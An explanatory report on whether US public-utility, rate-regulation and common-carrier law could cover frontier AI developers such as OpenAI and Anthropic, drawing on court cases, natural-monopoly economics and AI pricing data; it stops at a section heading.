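# How existing utility and licensing law fits frontier AI developers

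## How utility and licensing law decide whom they govern

Public-utility and licensing laws place special duties on particular kinds of business. A public utility is a business that the law requires to serve the public on regulated terms, usually because it supplies an essential service with little competition, as electricity and water companies do. A licence is official permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. Doctors, nuclear plants and exporters of some technologies need one. American legislators wrote most of these statutes with railways, telephone companies, power plants and drug makers in mind.

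In the past few years, U.S. officials and scholars have tried to fit several of these laws to frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models among the most capable of the day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Some of the attempts rely on existing statutes, and others would have Congress pass a new one modeled on an older law.

Utility and licensing laws both start by defining a covered entity, and only firms that meet the definition owe the statute's duties. A firm outside the definition is exempt from that statute even if its business closely resembles a covered one.

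The wartime Supreme Court case *Davies Warehouse Co. v. Bowles* (1944) depended entirely on whether a warehouse company was a "public utility". In 1942 Congress gave a federal Price Administrator power to cap prices across the economy, but exempted the rates of "any common carrier or other public utility" without defining "public utility". The company, based in Los Angeles, had applied to California's Railroad Commission for higher rates and won a 15 per cent rise. The federal cap would have cancelled that rise, so the company argued that it was a utility.

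The justices thought the exemption could plausibly cover any business traditionally regarded as a utility, any business a state regulates as one, or only a business that meets both tests. Two of the three lower-court judges had ruled against the warehouse, but the Supreme Court ruled for it, mainly because California already controlled its prices thoroughly and had not acted capriciously in classing warehouses as utilities. Only three states included warehouses in general in their statutory definition of a utility, and eight more included certain types, so an identical warehouse in another state might not have counted as a utility under the same federal wording.

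### From grain elevators to milk

For decades the Constitution limited which businesses' prices a legislature could control. Gillman, Graber and Whittington, in *American Constitutionalism*, trace the leading case, *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), to Midwestern farmers' anger at what railways and grain warehouses charged them. Illinois capped what Chicago's grain elevators could charge for storage. Munn, who owned one, argued that the cap took his property without due process of law, which the Fourteenth Amendment forbids.

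Munn lost by seven votes to two. Chief Justice Waite took his test from Lord Hale's seventeenth-century treatise on ports, which said that property "affected with a public interest" is no longer purely private. An owner who puts property to such a use must accept public control for as long as the use continues. Waite thought the grain elevators met this test because they stood in the "gateway of commerce" between the river and the railway tracks and took a toll from everyone who passed, and Illinois could reasonably treat them as virtual monopolies. Justice Bradley soon tied the whole doctrine to monopoly, according to vLex's *Affected With a Public Interest*.

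Justice Field, dissenting, saw no limit to the majority's rule. He wrote that a tailor's shop would stay private even if a legislature named it a public workshop, and that the public has some interest in housing, textiles and book printing. He accepted price control only for businesses that held a privilege from the state, such as public ferries or toll roads, because their owners had agreed to the conditions when they took the privilege.

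The Supreme Court later moved closer to Field's view. *Chas. Wolff Packing Company v. Court of Industrial Relations* (1923) concerned a Kansas law that declared food, clothing and fuel production to be affected with a public interest and let a three-judge tribunal fix wages in those industries. The Court recognised three groups of public businesses: holders of a public grant, such as railways and utilities; a few ancient callings, such as inns, cabs and grist mills; and businesses whose relation to the public had changed so much that government had come to regulate them. A legislature's declaration that a business belonged to one of these groups was not conclusive, and a business did not qualify merely by making goods and selling them to the public. The Court held that even if food preparation belonged in the last group, Kansas could not fix the wages of a meat packer with 300 employees and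 many larger rivals.

*Nebbia v. New York* (1934) ended that inquiry. Leo Nebbia, a grocer in Rochester, sold two quarts of milk for less than the state's minimum price of 9 cents a quart. The Court upheld the minimum price by five votes to four, although Justice Roberts's opinion (also reprinted by Gillman and colleagues) conceded that the dairy industry was not a public utility in the accepted sense. Roberts wrote that there was "no closed class or category" of businesses affected with a public interest, and that a price law satisfied due process unless it was arbitrary, discriminatory or plainly irrelevant to a policy the legislature was free to adopt. Justice McReynolds dissented, and he was right that the same reasoning would allow officials to set the price of groceries, shoes and labour.

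Under *Nebbia*, due process is unlikely to stop a legislature from regulating what an AI developer charges or whom it serves. The decision left other constitutional limits in place, and AI companies would probably raise two of them, freedom of speech and the old rule that a state may not set rates so low that they amount to confiscation. *Nebbia* only permits such regulation. A statute has to impose it, and most of the argument is now about what the wording of the statutes covers.

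### What the four instruments control

"Regulate AI like a utility" can mean several things, because utility and licensing law has at least four instruments, and each applies to a different part of a business.

| Instrument | What it controls | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Rate regulation | The price | Officials usually limit a firm's revenue to its allowed costs plus a fair return |
| Common-carrier duties | The choice of customers | The firm must serve all comers without unreasonable discrimination |
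| Licence | The act | Nobody may do the thing without permission, and the permission can carry conditions |
| Charter | The company | The state grants the right to operate as a particular kind of company, such as a national bank, and attaches continuing conditions |

A legislature can impose these requirements together or separately. California's Public Utilities Act, as the Supreme Court described it in the warehouse case, required a certificate before anyone opened a new warehouse, equal rates for every customer, and the commission's consent to any price change. An exporter, however, may need a licence and still be free to set its own prices, and New York fixed the price of Nebbia's milk without requiring him to sell any. Approval regulation, the system for new drugs, licenses a product based on tests its maker must carry out before sale.

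Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, add two related instruments from the same body of law: structural separation, which keeps a firm out of a neighbouring market, and interoperability rules, which make rival systems work together. The choice of instrument matters because each has a different justification. For example, falling prices weaken the case for rate regulation but not the case for a licence if the worry is that a model is dangerous.

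### What a frontier developer sells

Narechania and Sitaraman divide the AI industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. A frontier developer works mainly in the model layer. It gathers data and trains a model on a very large number of chips. Training produces the model's weights, the learned numbers that, together with its architecture, make up a working model. The developer can keep the weights on servers it controls and sell use of the model over the internet, including API access, which lets software developers call the model from their own programs. Or it can publish the weights, so that anyone can download the model, modify it and run it without the developer's help.

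Anthropic's finances are unusually well documented because the company filed a prospectus for a share sale on 26 October 2026. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reported that most of its revenue comes from businesses that pay by the token, the unit used to measure the text a model processes, and that it also sells subscriptions. Revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.29 billion. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reported that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over a year, and that the five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

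Computing is Anthropic's biggest cost, at $8.95 billion, or 55 per cent of revenue, in the same half-year, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Anthropic rents much of its computing power. It has committed at least $110 billion to Amazon and about $114.5 billion to Google over seven to ten years, and it must make many of these payments whether or not it uses the capacity. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* points out that Google and Amazon are also Anthropic's shareholders and resellers. Google also trains competing models in its own data centres.

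Older definitions fit frontier AI developers badly. At the time of the warehouse case, California's constitution defined a public utility as anyone "owning, operating, managing, or controlling" equipment used to provide certain services to the public. A developer that rents its servers from Amazon may or may not "control" them. The list of services is a bigger obstacle. It covered transport, telephone and telegraph messages, heat, light, water, power, storage and wharfage, and a developer sells none of these.

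Statutes usually define a business by what it does for the customer, which is hard to apply to a general-purpose model because it does so many things. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, liken such models to a Swiss army knife and cite research that sorted people's uses of them into at least a hundred categories. One model can draft a contract, answer a medical question and write software. A statute about any one of those acts covers only part of the business, which is why Coglianese and Crum doubt that a single law or lawmaker could govern all of it.

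Rate regulation and common-carrier duties assume a continuing service that officials can price or order a firm to provide. A developer that has published its model's weights may have no such service left to regulate, and it has no practical way to cut off anyone's access. Under Chief Justice Waite's reasoning in Munn v. Illinois, a grain elevator owner could escape public control by closing the elevator, but a developer cannot recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

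Utility regulation also assumes little competition. Narechania and Sitaraman describe an oligopoly, and Narechania has argued that machine learning has the traits of a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several. More recent evidence suggests more competition at the model layer. TechCentral.ie cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that models anyone can download trail closed ones by only about four months on average, and a calculation by the investment research firm Morningstar that the price of the same work at the same quality has fallen 97 per cent since the end of 2024. Those figures are hard to reconcile with a monopoly over models of a given quality. They leave largely open how much competition there is among the very newest models, or in the cloud layer underneath, where three firms dominate.

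Finally, a developer may compete with its own customers. A software company that builds a coding assistant on Anthropic's models buys its main input from a firm that also sells a coding agent. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) argues that shrinking profit margins on models are pushing developers into applications, where they can shut out the firms that depend on them. Utility law has long addressed this problem, so its tools may fit better here than elsewhere.

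It is harder to judge how long any definition would last. Brookings notes that communications law once kept telephone, cable and broadcasting in separate categories, until digital technology let the same networks carry all three, and it warns that lawmakers tend to define the future by what they know today. Narechania and Sitaraman are more confident, and argue that the basic layers of the industry are stable enough to regulate now. Those layers have lasted since they wrote, but firms have moved between them, and a statute that described a developer purely as a supplier of models would already miss part of what Anthropic sells.

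### Who decides a doubtful case

A company that disputes whether a legal definition covers it often argues with an agency first. For instance, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington in June 2026 to argue against an export control. An agency has only the jurisdiction a legislature gave it, so it must be able to point to words in a statute that cover the company. If they still disagree, the company can usually go to court.

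Until 2024 federal agencies had an advantage there. Under the 1984 *Chevron* doctrine, a judge who found a statute silent or ambiguous had to accept the agency's reading if it was permissible, even if the judge would have read the words differently. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Fishing companies had challenged a federal rule that could make herring boats pay up to $710 a day for the observers they had to carry. The fisheries statute named three groups that must bear such costs, and Atlantic herring boats were not among them, but two appeals courts upheld the rule under *Chevron*. The justices held that judges must find the best reading of a statute for themselves, and that deference is least appropriate when the question is how far an agency's own power extends. They cited as precedent the 1944 warehouse case, in which the Court had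 declined to defer to the Price Administrator on the meaning of "public utility".

Judges still review agencies' fact-finding and policy choices deferentially, and a careful, consistent agency view can persuade a court without binding it. Congress can also deliberately give agencies discretion by using words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable" in a statute. A commission with power to set reasonable rates would therefore have some room to decide what is reasonable for an AI model, but judges would decide whether that power covers AI models at all.

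A stricter rule, the major questions doctrine, may apply when an agency or a President claims a power of vast economic or political significance. It requires clear authorisation from Congress. The Supreme Court divided over the doctrine in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). President Trump had imposed tariffs under a 1977 emergency-powers act that lets a President "regulate" importation, and the Court held six to three that the act does not authorise tariffs. Only three of the six, Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, relied on the doctrine. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought ordinary interpretation was enough. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) concludes that the doctrine now looks "more tenuous".

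For an AI developer the difference may be small in practice, since all six refused to find a sweeping new power in a short, general phrase. The difference would matter most where a statute's ordinary meaning favours the agency and the doctrine is the only obstacle. Another of Roberts's reasons for ruling against the government was that no President had used the act for tariffs in half a century. A developer could make the same argument against the first use of an old statute on an AI model.

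Federal and state authorities may both claim the same company. Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law, and courts recognise three kinds:

- Express preemption: Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate a subject.
- Field preemption: federal regulation of a subject is so thorough that courts infer Congress left the states no room.
- Conflict preemption: a company cannot obey both laws at once, or the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

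A federal agency's rule can displace state law too, but only if Congress gave the agency power over the subject, so disputes over preemption are often disputes over the agency's jurisdiction. Where Congress has been unclear, courts have often sided with the states. The justices reasoned partly this way in the warehouse case, where they were reluctant to override a working state commission without a plain sign that Congress wanted them to.

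### Five questions for any statute

Five questions bring out how a law of this kind would apply to a new sort of company. California's warehouse law answers all of them:

1. Who is covered? Warehouses that served the public generally for payment.
2. What act does the law regulate? Opening a new warehouse, and charging for storage.
3. Which authority has jurisdiction? The state Railroad Commission, unless the federal Price Administrator could displace it.
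4. What duty follows? To hold a certificate if the warehouse was new, to treat customers equally, to charge approved rates and to file reports.
5. What happens on breach? The commission could suspend or revoke a certificate, and a customer could seek repayment of an unreasonable charge.

The answers depend on one another. In the warehouse case, coverage and jurisdiction were a single dispute, because the Price Administrator had no power over the company's rates if it counted as a public utility.

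## Setting the price of AI models as a utility price

No American agency has clear power to set what OpenAI or Anthropic charges for a model. The state commissions that set electricity and water rates can regulate only the services their statutes list, so Congress or a state legislature would probably have to pass a new law. The idea of treating AI as a utility is still popular. In *AI as a Public Utility*, Sitaraman (2026) finds it in outlets as different as Jacobin and Reuters, and quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as seeing a future where "intelligence is a utility like electricity or water".

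On paper, a statute modelled on electricity law could easily answer the five questions. It would cover companies above a certain size that sell access to models, and it would regulate the prices they charge. A commission would have jurisdiction. Companies would have to file their rates with it and charge only those rates, and any company that overcharged would owe refunds or fines. It is much less clear whether the commission could work out a sensible price, or whether the market is uncompetitive enough to need price regulation.

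### The argument from natural monopoly

Economists usually justify price control by natural monopoly, and the formal test for one is whether costs are subadditive. Write C(q) for the lowest cost of producing a quantity q. A market is a natural monopoly if, however its total demand divides into q1 and q2,

C(q1 + q2) < C(q1) + C(q2).

In the simplest case, a firm has a fixed cost F and a constant cost m for each unit it sells. If two firms sell q1 and q2 units, their total cost is 2F + m(q1 + q2). One firm could supply the same units for F + m(q1 + q2), which is F less. Competition is also unstable, because two rivals selling the same thing push the price down towards m, and at that price neither recovers F. If one leaves the market, the other can raise its price.

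Narechania based his 2022 argument about machine learning on this cost structure. Training a model takes far more computing than answering a query, so the average cost per query falls as use grows. He also described a network effect in which the first product in a market collects user data before any rival can, improves by training on it, and so attracts more users.

Narechania and Sitaraman later looked for concentration in each layer of the industry and found most of it in chips and cloud computing, the layers below the models. Their figures are largely from 2021 to 2023. Nvidia had between 80 and 95 per cent of the market for AI graphics chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, had 58.5 per cent of contract chip-making. The Dutch firm ASML was the only maker of the machines that print the smallest chips, and each machine cost up to $200 million. In cloud computing,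 Amazon had more than 30 per cent of the market and Microsoft about 20, with Google third. Cloud customers find it hard to switch providers because they have to rework their software and may have to pay a fee to move their data. Some told researchers they would not switch for a 20 per cent discount.

For models, the argument is more of a forecast. Narechania and Sitaraman expect computing and good data to cost so much that each class of application will have only one or a few foundation models (large general models on which other firms build products). They also expect firms that own several layers to use their strength in one layer to win another.

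They want government to act early because antitrust cases come after the harm and take years, and because an industry that has had time to grow can block rules it could not have stopped at the start. They borrow this last point from David Collingridge, who observed in 1980 that regulators know too little about a new technology while it is easy to control, and can no longer control it once they understand it.

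Their proposals are milder than the phrase "public utility" suggests. They describe rate-setting as one available tool, but for models they propose requiring developers to serve all comers at uniform prices, rather than having a commission set the price. They would also separate cloud computing from the layers above it and promote a common interface so that a software company could easily switch from an OpenAI model to a Google one. They also consider a publicly owned cloud to compete with the private ones, and are interested in cooperatives, whose users own the firm and so have no reason to overcharge themselves.

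Other advocates use the word "utility" for quite different programmes:

- Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* compares foundation models to electric infrastructure and pairs regulation with public jobs for displaced workers.
- The white paper *After the AI Crash*, listed in Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *governing artificial intelligence*, proposes utility-style regulation as one of several reforms for Congress to consider after a financial crash. Another is to turn stranded data centres into a public cloud.
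- Harvard's Ash Center recommends publicly owned computing, data and models, alongside utility-style rules for private firms.
- Bryson, in *Are AI companies and digital platforms etc new utilities?*, answers yes, but wants treaties between governments that would redistribute some of the companies' wealth. Price-setting plays no part in the plan.

### From costs to a price

Knowledge Problem's *Paying for Power in the Age of AI* describes the bargain behind American electricity rates. A state gives a utility a monopoly over a territory and obliges it to serve everyone there. In exchange the state controls its prices and investments, and lets it recover costs it has prudently incurred plus a regulated return. American Affairs calls the arithmetic "one big division problem": the utility's costs divided by the volume it sells. In symbols, the revenue a commission allows for a year is

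R = O + d + rB.

O is the year's operating cost, such as wages and electricity. The utility recovers the cost of its plant gradually, through a yearly depreciation charge, d. B is the part of that cost not yet depreciated, and r is the rate of return the commission allows on B.

Here is an invented example. A developer has operating costs of $10 billion a year and has spent $60 billion on plant, mostly chips. The commission allows a return of 10 per cent, and the developer sells 10 quadrillion tokens a year. The price then depends on how long the commission expects the plant to last. These are the figures when the plant is one year old:

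| | Six-year life | Three-year life |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (O) | $10bn | $10bn |
| Yearly depreciation (d) | $10bn | $20bn |
| Undepreciated investment (B) | $50bn | $40bn |
| Return at 10 per cent (rB) | $5bn | $4bn |
| Allowed revenue (R) | $25bn | $34bn |
| Price per million tokens | $2.50 | $3.40 |

A company may charge 36 per cent more for the use of the same chips if the commission expects them to last three years instead of six. The estimate matters less for a power line, because utilities recover the cost over decades and engineers can estimate fairly well how long a line will last. AI chips usually become obsolete before they wear out, and nobody knows how good the next generation will be. If the commission chose six years and the chips became obsolete after three, $30 billion of the investment would still be unrecovered. Either customers would keep paying for obsolete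 chips, or shareholders would take the loss. Shareholders who expected to take the loss would want a higher return from the start. A 20 per cent return would raise the price in the six-year case from $2.50 to $3.00.

Training costs raise another accounting problem. Suppose the developer also spends $6 billion on training a model. If the commission counts the whole sum as an operating cost in one year, the price goes from $2.50 to $3.10. If it treats the model as an asset that lasts two years, the price is about $2.83 when the model is a year old. Two years may be too long if a better model replaces it within months. The commission would also have to decide whether the developer can recover the cost of failed training runs. A utility normally recovers only prudent spending, and it is hard to say whether a failed run was imprudent or just research.

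One training run also serves many products. The same model may power an API, a chat subscription and a coding agent, and the developer may use its outputs to train a smaller model. Commissions have divided shared costs before, such as the cost of a telephone network used for both local and long-distance calls, but any formula is partly arbitrary. If the commission regulated the API but not the coding agent, the developer would want to assign as much of the training cost as possible to the API. Software companies that use the API to compete with the coding agent would then be helping to pay for it.

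Electricity regulators also set prices for a product that stays the same from year to year, whereas the value of a token depends on the model. An expensive model that solves a problem at the first attempt can cost less per task than a cheap one that needs five. Realtid's *Priskrig mellan ChatGPT och Anthropic* ("Price war between ChatGPT and Anthropic") notes that cost also depends on the effort setting, which controls how much computing a model spends on an answer. In tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at medium effort roughly matched the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3 at its highest effort, in both results and cost per task. A commission could try to set a price per task, but it would have to define what counts as a task.

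AI prices can also change faster than regulators can review them. Rate cases commonly take most of a year. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced a small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, on 26 June 2026 and cut its price by 80 per cent on 30 July. A regulator reviewing the original price would still have been collecting evidence at that point.

Free use is easier to handle in principle. If a fifth of the invented company's tokens went to people who pay nothing, the price for everyone else would rise from $2.50 to about $3.13. Utility commissions already approve similar subsidies, such as discounts for poor households. But a free chatbot is also advertising and may supply the developer with training data, so a commission would have to decide how much of the chatbot's cost to include in business customers' bills.

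### The incentive to build too much

In *Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint* (1962), Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson pointed out that this kind of regulation can reward a firm for buying plant it does not need. If the allowed return r is higher than the return investors require, k, then shareholders gain (r − k)B, which grows with B. If the invented company's investors required only 8 per cent, every extra $10 billion of undepreciated plant would bring them $200 million a year more than they required.

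In Averch and Johnson's model, the firm chooses capital and labour to maximise its profit while keeping its return within the limit. It ends up behaving as though capital cost only

k − λ(r − k)/(1 − λ),

where λ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how tightly the limit binds. This is less than k, so the firm uses more capital than the cheapest way of producing the same output would require. The result depends on r being above k, and studies of American power companies in the 1970s found mixed evidence for it.

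Frontier developers are already investing enormous sums without the encouragement of rate regulation. The Common Dreams opinion piece *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* puts Anthropic's reported computing commitments at $518 billion or more over the coming decade, and says Anthropic cannot cancel about 80 per cent of them. At present, Anthropic's shareholders and creditors bear most of the risk that this spending proves excessive. Rate regulation could shift much of that risk to customers.

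Rate-of-return regulation would also give Anthropic a reason to build its own data centres even where renting was cheaper, because the formula allows a return on capital investment but repays rent only as an operating cost. A commission would also have to check whether the rent was inflated, because Amazon and Google both supply Anthropic and own shares in it. They could profit from an inflated rent even if Anthropic's own return was limited. American regulators struggled for decades with a similar arrangement in the Bell telephone system, which bought its equipment from a sister company.

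### Is there a monopoly to control?

*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib 2026) accepts that training is expensive and queries are cheap, but argues that the ratio of training costs to running costs matters more than the size of the training bill. Its rough figures for OpenAI are $1 billion to train a model, $5 billion to run it for users, and more than $10 billion in revenue. On those numbers, two firms sharing the market would spend a total of $7 billion, compared with $6 billion for one firm. That still satisfies the inequality that defines a natural monopoly, if nothing else about costs changes, but the extra cost is only about 17 per cent. A second supplier could easily be worth that much to customers. The estimate leaves out most of a developer's research spending, and including it would strengthen the case for natural monopoly.

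Goldstein and Salib's more important point is that a follower does not have to pay what the leader paid. They cite an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level halves about every eight months. At that rate, a competitor could match a $1 billion model for $125 million two years later. OpenAI spent more than $100 million on GPT-4, the best model of 2023. By late 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a better model, V3, for just over $5 million, although that figure excludes the research behind it. Goldstein and Salib remark that the railways would not have been an especially harmful monopoly if the cost of laying track had halved every eight months.

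Goldstein and Salib also doubt that user data now give the leader much of an advantage. Developers increasingly improve models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Good problems and virtual environments are scarcer than records of what users typed. This seems right for mathematics and coding, but user data may still matter for work that a computer cannot check, a possibility they do not rule out.

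AI model prices have mostly fallen. OpenAI's best public model in the spring of 2025, o3, cost $10 per million input tokens at launch, and GPT-5, a better model, cost $1.25 that August. A cut a year later lowered Luna's input price from $1 to 20 cents, and Woolf notes that without it Luna would have been worse value than DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Anthropic dropped a planned price increase for Claude Sonnet 5. Realtid, citing the Financial Times, reports that customers' costs for the leading American companies' models had fallen by almost a quarter since mid-July, according to Silicon Data's index.

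Customers are also switching models. Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Here, Piling Pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic* describes software that sends easy work to cheap models and hard problems to expensive ones, which can cut the cost of some jobs by up to 95 per cent. Detail, a start-up that finds software bugs, moved 90 per cent of its workload from Claude and Google's Gemini to custom models and GLM, a Chinese model family. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, DeepSeek's share of AI usage rose from 1 per cent in April 2026 to 17 per cent in May. The Vercel figures cover a single platform whose customers can switch unusually easily, so they are weak evidence about the market as a whole.

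Customers' ability to switch developers would be a serious problem for a utility price. An electricity company can spread its fixed costs over households that cannot switch supplier. If the invented developer lost 40 per cent of its sales to a rival, it would need to charge between $3.50 and $4.17 per million tokens to recover its costs, depending on how far its operating costs fell with its sales. The higher price would drive away more customers, and the commission could not prevent this unless the law also protected the developer from competition.

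The evidence is more mixed for the best models. The Indian Express' *OpenAI slashes prices for Luna and Terra AI models* reports that OpenAI left the price of its flagship, Sol, unchanged in July, and that the cost of completing a task was rising even as tokens got cheaper. Semafor's *AI price war begins* reports that Anthropic's Fable costs roughly 50 times as much per token as DeepSeek's V4. Some of that gap must reflect the cost of running a larger model, but the gap also suggests that customers with hard problems have few alternatives, at least for some months.

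Prices are not falling everywhere, either. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter in November 2026* (2026) tracked 374 paid models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, and counted 129 price cuts and 123 price rises during the month. Only ten of these changes were to closed models, whose developers tend to leave a model's price alone and compete by releasing a new one.

Low prices do not settle the matter, because OpenAI and Anthropic were both losing billions of dollars a year when the price war began. They may be losing money because competition is fierce, or because they are spending heavily to outlast their rivals, as Narechania and Sitaraman would fear. In the second case, today's prices are a poor guide to what customers will pay later. The open-weight models are the best reason to doubt that explanation. If a developer raised its prices after its rivals had failed, any company with enough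 computing power could still sell access to the models already downloaded. This would limit what the survivor could charge, though the limit would be weaker if nobody was paying to train new open-weight models.

Narechania and Sitaraman respond that open models depend on the same concentrated markets for chips and cloud computing as closed ones, and that some come with conditions. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, for example, requires Meta's permission for any product with more than 700 million users. This is a good argument for regulating cloud providers, but a weaker one for setting the price of models.

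### Price control and the other tools

Goldstein and Salib would leave prices alone even if AI turned out to be a natural monopoly. They rely on work by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt in which innovation is greatest when firms face enough competition to keep improving but can still profit from a lead. A developer that earns high profits for six months and then loses them to imitators is close to that ideal. A commission setting prices would have to judge which improvements were worth paying for, and Goldstein and Salib think nobody can forecast the technology well enough to do that. They would rather let many companies make large bets and accept that most of the money will be wasted.

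This is a persuasive argument against cost-based rates, but regulators can control prices in other ways. When Britain privatised British Telecom in 1984, it capped the company's price increases at inflation minus three percentage points a year and let it keep any further savings. A cap like that weakens the incentive to overbuild, since extra plant does not automatically raise the allowed price. But somebody has to choose the number, and three points a year would be irrelevant next to the 97 per cent fall that Morningstar calculated. A cap that assumed another fall of that size could bankrupt a developer if progress slowed.

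Goldstein and Salib also see a contradiction in the utility programme. Traditional price control accepts one dominant firm and manages it, while a public cloud or subsidies for new entrants are meant to create more firms, so it makes little sense to recommend all of them for the same market.

Sitaraman in effect replies that utility regulation was "never a single blueprint". Legislators applied it to blacksmiths, wharves and insurers as well as railways, choosing businesses by overlapping similarities. Most supplied a service that other businesses needed, and something limited competition among them, such as natural monopoly, network effects or the cost of switching supplier. Legislators also had aims besides low prices, such as reliable service, universal access and fair treatment of the businesses that depended on a utility. Regulators can require companies to treat customers equally or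 make systems work together without estimating how long a chip will last.

Much of the dispute is therefore about different markets. Goldstein and Salib confine their analysis to general-purpose models and set aside the effects of one firm owning several layers, which worry Narechania and Sitaraman most. They also agree that chips and cloud computing look more concentrated than models do. If Congress wanted a commission to set a price in the AI industry, cloud computing would be an easier place to try this than models. Three firms dominate cloud computing, their customers find it hard to leave, and an hour's use of a given chip is a far more stable product than a million tokens. To set the price, the commission would still have to guess how long the chips will last.

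## Common-carrier duties to serve customers equally

Common-carrier law appeals to people who want to regulate AI models but doubt that anyone could set a sensible price for them. Railways and telephone companies traditionally had a duty to serve all comers. The same duty would limit a frontier developer's choice of customers, and might also limit its freedom to decide what its models refuse to do.

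Courts can sometimes impose a duty to serve customers equally without a new statute. In *Off the Rails*, Ray points out that anyone a common carrier turns away can sue under the common law, the rules judges have built up case by case. If a court held that ChatGPT was a common carrier, people could sue over refusals without waiting for Congress to act.

### Who counts as a common carrier

Judges do not agree on the test for treating a business as a common carrier. In a 2021 opinion, Justice Clarence Thomas listed three reasons that courts and scholars have given for doing so: the business holds itself out as open to the public, it has become a matter of public concern, or it has substantial market power.

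A chatbot seems to pass the holding-out test, since almost anyone can open an account with ChatGPT or Claude, and many users pay nothing. Users must accept a policy that prohibits some uses, but railways also have conditions of carriage, and a rule that applies to everyone does not show that a business picks its customers. Refusals are a bigger difficulty, because a chatbot may answer one question and decline the next based on what the user asked, whereas a railway does not normally inspect a parcel's contents to decide whether to carry it.

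API access is more mixed because small software companies can sign up online and pay the published price, much as chatbot users do, but large customers often negotiate their own terms. In a 1976 mobile radio case, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a business is not a common carrier if it decides case by case whether to deal with a customer and on what terms. Anthropic's work for the Pentagon is an extreme example of individual dealing. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Claude Gov, a separate set of models for national-security users, with a usage policy that allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. A company can be a common carrier for only part of its business, so a court could treat Anthropic as one when it sells at published prices and as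 a private contractor when it negotiates.

Ray would reject the argument at an earlier step. He thinks holding out matters only for businesses that carry people or physical goods, or give travellers lodging, because the old law existed to protect people who were far from home or had handed over their property. Chatbots and APIs don't provide any of these services.

The public-interest test goes back to *Munn v. Illinois*, and Ray argues that *Munn* stretched it far beyond its original meaning. Before then, he writes, it covered businesses that had accepted a privilege from the state, such as a legal monopoly, public money or the power to take land for their lines. Frontier developers do not need such a privilege to train or sell a model. Werbach's *Is Uber a Common Carrier?* offers a looser version of the test, listing features that utilities tend to share: they supply something society depends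 on, connect people through a network, tend towards monopoly and collect a lot of personal information. Chatbots collect personal information, and some people now depend on them, but they do not connect users to one another as a telephone network does. API access is closer to infrastructure because many other products run on it.

The evidence of market power is weak. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) cites estimates by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic received 40 per cent of business spending on model APIs in 2025, OpenAI 27 per cent and Google 21 per cent. These are large shares, but OpenAI held half the market at the end of 2023, and a company that can lose so much of its share in two years does not have a secure monopoly. Ray would abandon the market-power test.

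Self-service API access therefore looks like the best candidate for common-carrier treatment, and the most plausible ground is that the developer holds itself out as serving the public. Even that argument fails if a court requires a common carrier to carry something.

### Ohio's case against Google

On 8 June 2021, Ohio's attorney general, Dave Yost, asked an Ohio court to declare Google Search a common carrier, which would have stopped Google from favouring its own products in search results. MediaPost's *Google Defeats Ohio Suit Over Search Results* reports his theory that Search qualifies because it is open to all web users and Google earns advertising revenue by transporting information to them.

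Judge James Schuck ruled for Google in August 2025. According to Jones Day (2025), the firm that represented Google, he found that the company did not undertake to transport people or property for hire and did not provide its search results "indifferently". On the first point, Schuck wrote that even if a search result counts as a product, it is Google's own, compiled anew for each user (quoted in Goldman 2025, *Google Search Isn’t a “Common Carrier” (DUH)*). On the second, he reasoned that a common carrier does not select what it carries, while Google selects what users see at every stage (reported in MLex 2025, *Google not a common carrier, Ohio state court judge rules*).

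Yost appealed and lost, five years to the day after he filed the suit. According to Reason's *Google Isn't a Common Carrier, Ohio Court of Appeals Rules*, the appeals court found that Google Search failed both parts of Ohio's traditional test. Bloomberg Law's *Google Beats Ohio's Attempt to Strictly Regulate Search Function* (2026) reports that Judge Andrew King did not think the courts were the right place to address the issues behind the suit.

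Both of Schuck's grounds apply even more strongly to a chatbot, because a model composes its answer, while Google's results at least point to pages that other people wrote. *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?*, which Lawrence wrote in 2024 while he was policy director of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, similarly distinguishes telephone networks, as "passive pipes", from models, which produce the content. The same is true of an API, since the customer sends one text and receives a different one.

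The Ohio decisions interpret one state's common law, so they do not bind courts elsewhere. They do not address how federal law classifies telecommunications services, and they would not stop a legislature from creating a similar duty by statute. Such a statute would have to survive a First Amendment challenge. The First Amendment was Google's other main defence, and Jones Day notes that Schuck did not need to rule on it.

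### Forcing a company to carry speech, or to produce it

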